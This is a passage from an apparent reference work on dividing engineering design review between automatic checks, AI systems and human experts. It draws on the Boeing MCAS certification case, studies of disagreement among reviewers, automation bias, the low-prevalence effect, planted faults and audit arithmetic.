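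The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to an existing trim system. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 revision, but key certification engineers didn't. An international team of aviation regulators had found in 2019 that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had also rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", one grade below "hazardous", assuming pilots would quickly recognise and correct it.

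The European method came into force after the FAA had certified the aircraft, so nobody applied it to MCAS at the time. Applying it in retrospect shows that the result depends heavily on how the item is described.

| How the applicant describes the item | Novel | Complex | Critical | Class if the record is high | Class if the record is medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new flight-control function | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 4 |
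| An extension of the existing trim system | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| The same extension, with failure rated only "major" | No | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |
| The 2016 revision alone, as a change of settings | No | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |

If the applicant had a high record, the regulator could have examined a large amount of evidence or none for the same software. The applicant also has a reason to prefer the lower rows. In a 2013 document published by a US House committee that investigated the crashes, Boeing noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. Novelty is a useful criterion, but the firm that pays for the extra review is a poor choice to judge it.

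The label can matter even more than the table suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) allows firms with a proven record to certify some major changes themselves, provided the novelty is limited. This saves effort on changes that really are familiar, but it also means that calling a change familiar can remove the need for the regulator's approval.

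The flight panel's guidance would have corrected the third row, however Boeing rated the failure, because the guidance treats any change to a flight-control function's performance as critical. That includes a change to its gains, the numbers that set how strongly the system responds. The fourth row would still be class 1 if the firm had a high record. A careful reviewer could argue that operating at low speed made the revision novel, which would raise it to class 2, but the regulator would still read only a small part of the evidence.

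The rule on updates is more promising. Applicants must tell the agency about events that could change its involvement, and the agency must revise its decision when new information appreciably changes the risk. If Boeing had reported that MCAS now acted at low speed and moved the stabilizer more than four times as far, the whole function would have been due for reclassification. That would have worked only if the report had reached the engineers assessing the function's safety.

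### Small changes proposed by an AI

An AI system that repairs designs makes many small changes. It might replace one long rod with two because the supplier doesn't stock the long one, and describe this as a fabrication detail. That description may be accurate about the fabrication, but neither the AI nor the person who asked for the change should decide whether it is routine.

An office can instead classify a change by the parts it affects. It would list the parts whose failure could kill someone, such as the connections that hold up a floor, the stairs people escape by and the code that moves a control surface. Any change to a listed part, or to something that part depends on, would go to an expert, however small the change. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC No 1 to 21.B.100(b) Level of involvement (LoI)* similarly puts every critical case among minor changes and repairs in the highest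 of three classes, whatever the firm's record. This rule is stricter than the matrix for major projects and suits AI-generated changes better.

A change wrongly classified as minor can still bypass the regulator completely. In aviation, a minor change is by definition one with no appreciable effect on safety, so the firm has to decide that a change is harmless before this table applies. EASA notes that a minor change normally reaches the agency only if the firm has no design approval or the change falls outside the terms of that approval.

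If a program can calculate the effects of a change, it should do so before anyone chooses a label. For the hotel, it would have compared the load on every connection before and after the change and shown that the load on the nuts under the upper walkway had doubled. An office could flag any increase above, say, 5% on a listed part. This simple check doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem.

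However, the check works only if the model includes the connections, which designers often leave for the steel fabricator to work out. A program that records the walkway only as "supported" would report no change. If the model lacks the part that changed, the check should return "undecided" and send the change to an engineer.

Each new version also has to be compared with the last version an expert approved. If an AI makes twelve changes and each adds 2% to the load on a beam, no single change exceeds the 5% limit, but the total increase is 27%. The highway standard, as written, handles this fairly well. Any deviation from the agreed design basis makes the approval invalid until the authority agrees to a revision, and an approval lapses after three years if construction hasn't started.

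Flagging every change to a listed part will produce many false alarms. If an AI proposes 300 changes in a week and 30 of them touch a listed part, an engineer has to read all 30, and most will be harmless. The other 90% would still be handled automatically. The engineer can also read only each change and its recalculated effects, as long as those effects don't reach further than expected.

Keeping the list complete is a bigger difficulty. Kang recognises the same problem with the register of regulated functions and proposes reviewing it every three months, but the scheme can still misclassify a task if the register is wrong and the program's confidence is high. Someone who didn't realise that a failure at the nut under the upper beam could kill people would have left it off the list. A better starting point is to treat every structural connection as critical and require an engineer to give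 a written reason for removing one from the list.

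## When automatic checks do better than experts, and when worse

Sending a design to an expert helps only if the expert is more likely than the program to judge it correctly. Experts often disagree with one another, while a program gives the same result each time it checks the same design. But a consistent result can still be wrong, and experts know things about sites, parts and rules that aren't in the drawing.

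### How far reviewers disagree

In the first phase of a US trial called AutoCodes, the organisers sent the same 137 sheets of plans for a Target store to plan checkers in 13 jurisdictions. The checkers reviewed only access and exits, where most of the rules concern distances and clearances. According to ENR's *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review*, one jurisdiction raised a single issue, another raised 43, and the rest were spread out in between. The organisers had planned to use these reviews as a baseline for testing software, but scaled the trial back when they saw the results. The International Code Council announced the end of this phase in a press release, *Code Council, Fiatech Partner to Complete First Phase of Automated Code Checking* (2012).

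The counts probably overstate the disagreement, because one reviewer may list ten narrow doors separately while another covers them in one comment, but that can hardly explain a range from 1 to 43. Bill Gould, a member of the trial's committee, told ENR that the organisers didn't know what the reviewers had looked at. The office that raised one issue may have read every sheet and been lenient, or it may have stopped early.

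Bridge inspectors also differ in how they rate the same bridge. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 US state agencies examined the same test bridges with the same instructions and tools. They rated the condition of each part from 0 to 9, and a single part received up to five different ratings. The study predicts that only 68% of ratings will fall within one point of the average. The inspectors were examining standing bridges rather than designs, but this was their ordinary job.

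Bridge inspectors' ratings appeared to vary with their eyesight, their fear of traffic, the light, and how rushed they felt. Light and haste change from day to day, so the same inspector would probably rate the same bridge differently on another visit. Target also complained of inconsistent plan reviews within single jurisdictions, although it's unclear from the complaint whether two reviewers disagreed or one changed their mind.

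*First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which 106 people reviewed code with two planted defects. About a third found neither, a third found one and a third found both. If everyone had had a 50% chance of finding each defect, half would have found exactly one. Only about a third did, which suggests that some people reviewed much better than others, so the result depends on who reviews the code.

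Reviewers disagree even about faults someone else has already pointed out. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and each pair of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments.

Reviewers can disagree without either having made a mistake. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a proposed change to the Qt software library that one reviewer approved and another blocked because they thought it should cover more. They argued for five days without agreeing, and the author abandoned the change a month later. No check of the code could have settled the dispute, because it was about what the change should do.

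### Consistent and correct

The AutoCodes organisers also ran Solibri on the 3D model of the store. ENR's *Minutes, Not Hours* reports that it took about a minute, compared with four or five hours for a typical manual review, and found a ramp that was too short, which every human reviewer had missed. It also kept a log of everything it checked. (These figures come from Gould, whose employer supplied other plan-review software for the trial.)

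The same program wrongly failed a mechanical room. Nobody had labelled the room in the model, so the program applied the standards for public spaces. It would fail that room, and every other unlabelled mechanical room, on every run.

Running a program twice shows whether it is consistent, but not whether it is accurate. Suppose handrails make 50 stairs in a batch of plans too narrow, and the program measures from wall to wall. It will pass all 50 every time. Now suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of such faults, and their errors are independent. The first misses ten of the stairs, and the second catches eight of those ten. The reviewers disagree on 16 stairs, but only two bad ones get past both of them.

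When reviewers disagree, their disagreement also shows the office where to look again, which the program's output does not. But the program is easier to correct, while reviewers who overlook handrails may need repeated reminders.

A language model that reviews designs can be consistently wrong as well. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a small study of code review, planted one bug in each of several short functions. One bug was in the method for estimating an interest rate between two known values. The study reports that all five AI reviews of that function raised concerns about whether the data was sorted, then declared the function correct. Across the functions, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much knowledge of the field the reviewer needed.

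Language models don't always review consistently. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a second review of the same code sometimes changed the verdict. An office that replaces its plan checkers with a language model may therefore lose their expert knowledge and still have some of the inconsistency it had before.

### What experts know

*Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (Gass, 2026) describes the electrical design of a house's heat-pump system with two outdoor units, each of which also powered an indoor unit. The designer asked an AI tool to choose the wires and the breakers, which cut off the current if it rises too high. The larger unit's label required a circuit that could carry at least 22 amps and a breaker rated at no more than 30 amps.

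| | AI's first answer | AI's answer after questions | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker for the smaller unit | 20 amps | 25 amps | 25 amps |
| Breaker for the larger unit | 25 amps | 30 amps | 30 amps |
| Copper wire, both units | 12 gauge | 10 gauge (thicker) | 10 gauge |
| Wiring method | Ordinary indoor cable | Wires rated for wet locations | Wires rated for wet locations |

The AI also sometimes proposed single-pole breakers, which would disconnect only one of the two live wires in a 240-volt circuit. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had assumed a typical indoor circuit. The designer helped mainly by knowing what to ask. When the designer mentioned the voltage, the outdoor location or the relevant table in the electrical code, the AI corrected that part of the design.

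The study covers one house and treats the designer's final choices as correct, which is a little generous. It sizes the wire by adding 25% to the minimum current on the label, but US electricians normally treat that minimum as already including the margin, in which case some of the extra copper was unnecessary. Gass also acknowledges that the thinner wire met the requirement for the smaller unit. The designer used the thicker wire anyway so that both circuits would match and be easier for a later electrician to inspect or change. No rule required this, but it is the sort of choice people make after working on other people's wiring.

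Experts also know how parts behave and how people make them. A bracket can have every hole in the right place and still be impossible to bolt on because no spanner fits behind it. In electronics, Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRCY* that a standard rule check confirms that a chip's reset pin is connected to something, but not that it's connected to the circuit the chip's manufacturer specifies. They work for a company that sells an AI reviewer for this purpose. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a physicist used AI to explore designs for a particle detector. The AI quickly assembled the numbers for each comparison, and the physicist, who had practical experience of detectors, recognised when it had chosen an unsuitable technology.

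An expert who knows why a rule exists can better judge when an exception is safe. Standards for public spaces protect people who don't know the building, so a plan checker can accept a mechanical room that doesn't meet them if only technicians enter it. Permit staff in Seattle sometimes waive a requirement for a survey. The same knowledge can lead an expert to ask for more than the code requires. The American Institute of Architects (AIA, 2025) reminds its members that codes generally set minimum standards, which members should exceed when their professional judgement calls for it.

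Some of the disagreement among reviewers must also come from their freedom to depart from the rule. An office that forbids all exceptions will get more consistent reviews but reject some good mechanical room designs.

Experts catch some errors only because they know something the brief left out. *Buildrix* (2026) compared AI agents with engineers on eight building-engineering tasks. A clear, structured request raised the agents' average score from 27 to 75. Supplying expert knowledge didn't improve the average, and it sometimes limited the agents to the quality of the expert's own method. The study covered only eight tasks, and they involved design rather than review. Still, telling the AI at the start that the heat pump stood outdoors and ran on 240 volts would probably have prevented several of its errors. It is harder to think of every such fact in advance, which an expert reviewing the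 finished design doesn't have to do.

### Comparing a check with an expert

A fair comparison needs correct answers that come from neither the automatic checks nor the experts, and few engineering studies have them. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) used the next best method, comparing a program's verdicts with an expert's. AI models generated circuit schematics, and the program checked their structure. A senior circuit-board designer with more than ten years' experience then judged 300 of the schematics, about half of which had passed, without knowing the program's verdicts or which model had produced each one.

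Measured against the designer's judgement, the program had a missed-fault rate of 5.6% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on one set of tasks, and 7.6% and 1.9% on the other, which drew on a much wider range of commercial chips. The program's verdicts were therefore close to an experienced designer's. But the study counted every disagreement as the program's error, so it couldn't have shown that the program was the better judge, even if it was. A second designer would have helped, because experts might differ from each other by more than 5.6%.

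People do worse than automatic checks when a fault is measurable but hard to see. In *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025), two PhD students with CAD experience judged whether the AI-generated part and the reference part in each of 180 pairs showed the same design. They agreed on 159 pairs, but their verdict on those matched a strict test based on measurements only 76.1% of the time. In 27 of the 159 pairs, an AI model that judged pictures disagreed with a measured score, and the students sided with the model in 23. The students and the model both judged appearance, so a second opinion from a vision model adds little where dimensions matter.

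A reviewer's measured accuracy can depend considerably on which answers are counted as correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* estimates what share of AI reviewers' rejections would be of sound code if one program in ten were faulty. The estimate is 59.2% with one set of labels and 34.7% with another. Before relying on a claim that a program does better or worse than experts, it is therefore important to know who decided the correct answers.

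### When the divided process gets more designs right

Tan gives a formula for comparing two ways of doing the same recurring job. In one, people do all the work. In the other, an AI drafts each design, a gate releases the drafts it accepts, and people do the rest. A design counts as right if it meets the requirement.

Assume for now that people do as well as before on the jobs left to them. Those jobs then come out the same either way, and only the released ones matter. On these, call the share that people would have got wrong *q*. The gate has two sources of error. A share *η* of the released designs break the formal rule, and a share *γ* satisfy the formal rule but fail the requirement because of the specification gap. A few of the designs that break the rule meet the requirement anyway, and this share, *ω*, has to be added back. With *A* for the automation rate,

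gain = *A* × (*q* − *η* − *γ* + *ω*)

The gain over all-human work is the increase in the share of all designs that come out right. It equals the people's error rate on the released cases, minus the gate's error and the specification gap, plus the small correction, all multiplied by the automation rate.

Suppose the gate releases 60% of designs, its error is 0.5%, the specification gap is 1%, and the correction is small enough to ignore.

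| People's error rate on the released cases | Calculation | Change in right designs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 × (1% − 0.5% − 1%) | 3 fewer |
| 1.5% | 0.6 × (1.5% − 0.5% − 1%) | None |
| 2% | 0.6 × (2% − 0.5% − 1%) | 3 more |
| 4% | 0.6 × (4% − 0.5% − 1%) | 15 more |

A sound deterministic gate releases only designs that satisfy the formal rule, so *η* and *ω* are both zero and the specification gap is the only remaining source of error. The gate then does better than people if their error rate is above 1%, rather than 1.5%. If the formal rule also captured the requirement perfectly, the gate could never do worse than people, and a poor AI would only mean that fewer drafts were released. This is the strongest case for automatic checks, and it applies much better to a chip factory's layout rules than to a requirement that stairs be safe to use.

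The formula counts dangerous and trivial faults equally, and it leaves out the time people spend. An office might accept three fewer correct designs per 1,000 to save its staff 600 tasks when the designs are for garden sheds, but it shouldn't do so for escape stairs.

### Easy cases and hard ones

The error rate *q* covers only the cases the gate releases, which are usually the easy ones. Suppose people get 5% of 1,000 designs wrong overall, with 6 mistakes on the 600 easy designs (1%) and 44 on the 400 hard ones (11%). A manager who puts 5% into the formula will expect 21 more correct designs. If the gate releases exactly the easy ones, there will actually be three fewer.

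Experts seem to differ much less on easy material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined how people and language models label texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. If each text has a right answer, at least one expert is wrong whenever two disagree, so their average error rate was at least half their disagreement rate, or 3.5% on the easy texts and 20% on the hard ones. Labelling texts isn't engineering, but an office that judges its experts by the hard cases they argue about will probably overestimate the benefit of automating the easy ones.

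Measuring *q* takes some effort, because once the gate releases a design, nobody sees what a person would have done with the same job. The office would have to give people a sample of those jobs without the AI's draft, then find out which results were wrong. Estimating a rate of about 1.5% to within half a percentage point would take roughly 2,300 jobs. Few offices will do this, but without it they can't tell whether the first or the second-last row of the table applies to them, and those rows support opposite conclusions.

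The assumption about the remaining work matters just as much. With *q* at 2%, the gate produces three more correct designs per 1,000, but that gain disappears if people's error rate on the other 400 rises by only 0.75 percentage points. The rate might rise because people now face only difficult cases all day, or because they rely too much on the AI's rejected draft. It might also fall, since they have more time for each case. Tan suggests hiding the rejected draft or having people reach their own view before they see it, but acknowledges that neither step proves the draft has no influence.

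### Joint decisions and divided work

Much of the research on combining people and AI concerns a different arrangement, in which both work on the same decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

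When people were better than the AI, the combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One study in the review shows both patterns with the same experimental design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

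Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. People who did little better than chance on the hotel reviews presumably couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by an average effect size of 0.22, but the true effect could plausibly lie between −0.42 and 0.87. The well-known finding that combinations do worse is therefore evidence about joint decisions, and very weak evidence about a review in which a program releases some designs by itself.

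Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and the October run covered 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35.

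This time, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. This is encouraging for divided review, but the evidence is weak because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They call these results exploratory and ask for controlled experiments.

A few studies have tested dividing work between AI and people, though none in engineering review. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) recruited 800 people to assign patients to appointments in an imaginary hospital. The researchers used the results to build a system that splits each task between an algorithm and a person so that the expected result is at least as good as either would achieve alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) breaks questions into smaller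 problems and gives people only those on which the AI has low confidence. It left out one set of factual questions because the AI alone scored 98.3%, leaving people little to improve. The breast-screening system CoDoC is still the most persuasive success.

Some decisions in a divided review are still joint. An expert who sees the program's "fail" before looking at a flagged stair is judging the same case as the program, much as in the older experiments. If the program measures more accurately than the expert, letting the expert overrule it may make the result worse. But the expert is probably stronger when the program returns "undecided" because it can't distinguish a handrail from a wall. In the experiments, combinations did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two.

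## How automatic results change a reviewer's judgement

An expert who already knows what a program found looks at a design differently. The expert may accept a wrong result, or stop looking for faults where the program found none. And if the checks work well, the remaining faults are easier to miss because they are rare.

### Missing what the program did not flag

Over-reliance takes two forms. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a fault because the program didn't flag it. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts something that the program got wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that experts and beginners both make these errors, as do teams and individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent them. People also watch an automatic system less carefully when other tasks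 compete for their attention, and simple practice doesn't prevent this. The review is much older than today's AI, but it suggests that an office can't solve the problem by telling its staff to be careful.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how automatic reviews affect human reviewers. They asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, to review small programs containing planted faults. The developers did some reviews from scratch, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and others starting from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as the work of a program.

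| What the developer started with | Planted faults in the finished review | Different lines of code that the 24 reviews commented on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 371 |
| A list of every planted fault | Usually 100% | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers kept 89% of the points in them. Yet their finished reviews were no more complete than those of developers who had no help. If they had also searched as well as they did on their own, they would have found about half of the other 58%, for a total of about 71%. (This estimate mixes an average with a median and assumes that the faults GPT-4 missed were no harder to find.) But they mostly stayed with the lines GPT-4 had flagged. They didn't save time either, even with the complete list, because they still had to check each comment against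 the code.

In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a developer whose company used an automated review tool worried that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it." That would have been a bad assumption at the time. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared GPT-4's comments on 240 proposed code changes with those of human reviewers and found that GPT-4 had spotted only 10% of the problems the humans raised. Newer models surely find more, but reviewers may also trust them more.

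### Judging before seeing the result

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has submitted their own, but they didn't test this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method outside engineering. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice.

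Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The share of cases that come out right is then

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The final decision is correct when the first person and the AI are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second person settles it correctly. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the final decision is correct 92.8% of the time, and the second person has to judge 26% of the cases.

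Real errors overlap, so Berger and colleagues calculated how the method would have worked on about 41,000 judgements that people had already made. The ten datasets covered subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. In all ten, the method did better than people who received AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of the cases, depending on the dataset.

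| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Right after the person saw the AI's advice | Right after a second person decided |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, whether the AI's advice was good or bad. Judging first therefore protects a reviewer against wrong results, but it can also make the reviewer ignore correct ones. A second person avoids this problem but tends to make the same mistakes as the AI. Over all cases, the method did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the method is better only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right 77% of the time in these datasets, but it will be right less often on the difficult cases that an office flags, so agreement with the AI should count for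 less on those cases.

An office could have its architect read a plan and write down any problems before seeing the program's list of problems. The architect should still get the program's measurements at the start, because there is little point in measuring a stair twice. If the architect disagrees with a measurement, someone should measure again instead of relying on the architect's impression.

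### Explanations that persuade

A program that explains its verdict might help the reviewer spot a bad one. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people recruited online, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

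On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, and with an explanation as well, they were right 88% of the time. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy for people to see.

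Explanations written by a person didn't significantly improve accuracy either, but people liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. An office that asks its reviewers which display they prefer may therefore choose one that doesn't help them find faults.

Newer experiments show much the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in three out of four cases. When the advice was richer, people accepted more of the right advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). If rejecting wrong advice always led to the right answer, overall accuracy would have risen from about 62% to 67%, because most of the advice was right. Under the same assumption, richer advice would lower accuracy if the AI were right less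 than about 47% of the time.

Knowing the subject helps reviewers a little when the AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and members of the public AI suggestions about tutoring decisions. When the suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Some would have been wrong anyway, although people who saw no suggestions did better. Adding written reasoning made over-reliance worse, and when it was the only explanation, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the public. Highlighting the relevant passage had no notable effect.

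A language model's explanation may also have little to do with its verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code, and that more elaborate instructions could lead them to give persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts.

Explanations can still help if they make a result easy to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research which found that they reduce blind acceptance only when checking the advice becomes easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Citing sources worked better than explaining because it encouraged people to accept right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. For a stair, the equivalent is to mark on the drawing where the program measured 860 millimetres and cite the clause that sets the minimum. An architect can then check in seconds whether the program measured to the wrong side of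 the handrail. A paragraph about why the stair is unsafe would take longer to read and provide weaker evidence.

### When faults become rare

Good automatic checks leave few faults for people to find, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

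Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could distinguish them from other things about as well as when targets were more common, but they were much more inclined to say that no target was there. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from beginners. The true effect is probably smaller than the pooled estimate, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

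These experiments used medical images, baggage, everyday objects, shapes and letters, so they didn't test the effect on design review. The effect may differ there, because a search through a picture usually takes seconds and ends in a yes or a no, while a plan checker may read for hours and nearly always finds something to comment on. But people doing either task have to decide when to stop looking, so some of the effect probably applies to design review too.

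Automatic checks can be worthwhile even if reviewers miss a larger share of faulty plans when those plans are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty, and a reviewer who reads them all misses 20% of the faulty ones, so ten get through. If automatic checks remove 40 of the faulty plans and the reviewer misses 30% of the remaining ten, only three get through. The office would have expected two if it had assumed that the reviewer would still miss 20%.

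The assumption matters more for very rare faults. In the earlier balcony example, each $200 review saved $400 on average, assuming reviewers caught 80% of the faults. If they caught only 40%, a review would save $200, just enough to cover its cost. Reviewing every balcony is therefore worth the money only if the office can keep its reviewers checking carefully through thousands of sound ones.

A good flagging rule helps here because faults are more common among the designs it flags. In the first example in this reference, 5% of all the house plans had a faulty stair, compared with 30% of the flagged ones. The expert who reads the flagged plans sees faults often enough to keep expecting them.

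### Planted faults and limits on volume

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats partly by planting fake ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was planted, and one who misses too many has to retrain.

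Becker and colleagues tested whether planting also improves detection of real targets. Students searched for two rare letters among similar ones, and after each planted target the screen showed them where it was. In one experiment, planting raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. An office that plants only narrow stairs should therefore not expect its reviewers to find more low beams.

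The planted targets were also very frequent, with 50 for every 150 ordinary searches. No office could practically plant errors in one plan in four, and the experiments don't show whether planting them in one in a hundred would make reviewers more alert. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to people expecting more targets, so a very low rate may have little effect.

Planting a few faults is still a good way to measure attention. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate is that they catch 80% of such faults, though with only 20 faults the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The office can use that estimate in its cost rule instead of a guess. The office also has to keep a clean copy of each plan and make sure nobody builds the version with planted faults.

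Most other remedies for the rarity effect have failed in the laboratory. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also increased false alarms. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't work. In other experiments that Becker and colleagues describe, showing people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at didn't help either. Having reviewers tick a box to confirm they have read every sheet is unlikely to work better.

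Telling reviewers after every case whether they were right can make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger tendency to answer "nothing there" in experiments with this kind of feedback, presumably because most of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Few design offices could give such feedback anyway, since they seldom learn which released plans were faulty.

The evidence for limiting how many designs a person reviews in a day is indirect. People watch automatic systems less carefully when they have competing tasks, and probably also when they are tired, but neither finding shows how many designs a day is too many. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists fatigue and automation bias among the subjects that need controlled studies in the review of AI-written code. An office could set its own limit by comparing how many planted faults its reviewers find in the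 first and last two hours of the day.

The review process should also limit what the program shows reviewers. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviews that started from GPT-4's comments were about 70% longer than reviews that started from scratch. They listed more minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

### Auditing designs that passed

Planted faults measure how well people check the designs they receive. They don't measure the quality of the designs that the gate released, so the office also needs an expert to read a random sample of those. The case for such audits is arithmetical, but the same arithmetic shows that a small audit can miss many faults.

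The office releases 8,500 plans a year, 16 of them faulty. If it audits 5%, an expert reads 425 plans at a cost of $85,000, and on average fewer than one of them is faulty. If the expert catches 80% of faults, the audit will find nothing in just over half of all years, so a clean audit doesn't show that the released plans are sound. But small audits are good for detecting a large increase in faulty plans. If a software update broke a check and 2% of the released plans were now faulty, the same audit would find about seven, and the chance of finding none would be about one in a thousand.

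The rarity effect is strongest for the auditor, because only 0.19% of the released plans are faulty. The office can reduce it by mixing the auditor's sample with the 1,500 flagged plans, about 120 of which are faulty, so that more than 6% of the combined pile is faulty. This works only if reviewers can't tell which plans passed, so they would have to write down their own findings before opening the program's results.

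### What a useful flag contains

Reviewers also need flags that make clear what they have to decide. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined AI review comments on GitHub and found that programmers acted more often on concise, specific comments and left many vague ones unaddressed.

The robot-hand procedure Task2Hand, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, prescribes the contents in more detail. The AI agent must give the person the options described earlier (at most three), the current candidate design, and the first test that the design hasn't passed, with the evidence.

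The reviewer can look at pictures, videos and measurements of the hand, and doesn't have to read its code. They answer by choosing an option, changing the limits on what the agent may alter, authorising the expensive training stage, or stopping. The system records each answer with the current state of the design, so that someone can later trace how the hand was designed.

The first failed test matters because the tests build on one another. If a hand can't hold an object still, there is little to learn from testing whether it can turn the object. The procedure therefore includes no claims about tests after the first failure. It has separate labels for tests that haven't run and tests that ran under relaxed conditions to find the cause of a failure, and neither label counts as a pass. Plan review could copy this. If a flag read "clear width 860 millimetres, fail; headroom not checked", the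 architect would know that nobody had examined the low beam.

Wang and colleagues measured the hands and the tests, but not the person's decisions. In simulation, their final hand turned a six-sided block successfully in 45.6% of attempts, compared with 37.3% for an existing hand. After one round of automatic redesign with the procedure, the hand could still catch and hold an object in 164 of 165 trials, compared with only 14 after a round without it. This is good evidence that rerunning earlier tests protects earlier progress, though it comes from a single round with the procedure and a single round without it. It doesn't show whether three options are better than one or six, whether the person chose well, or whether a different kind of flag would have led to a better hand.

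*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* provides some evidence that showing people alternative answers helps. People answered 122 questions that the AI was unsure about, and the AI's first choice was right on 46 of them. Seeing the AI's two best answers made people 17.4 percentage points more accurate on those 46 questions and 5.3 points more accurate on the other 76, though the smaller gain could be chance. So the alternatives helped mainly when the AI's first choice was right, but they didn't appear to mislead people when it was wrong.

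Options can still narrow a reviewer's thinking. If an AI offers to move the wall, shorten the landing or thin the handrail, the architect may not consider turning the stair around. Every list of options should therefore include "none of these" and a space to explain why.

### Learning from overrides

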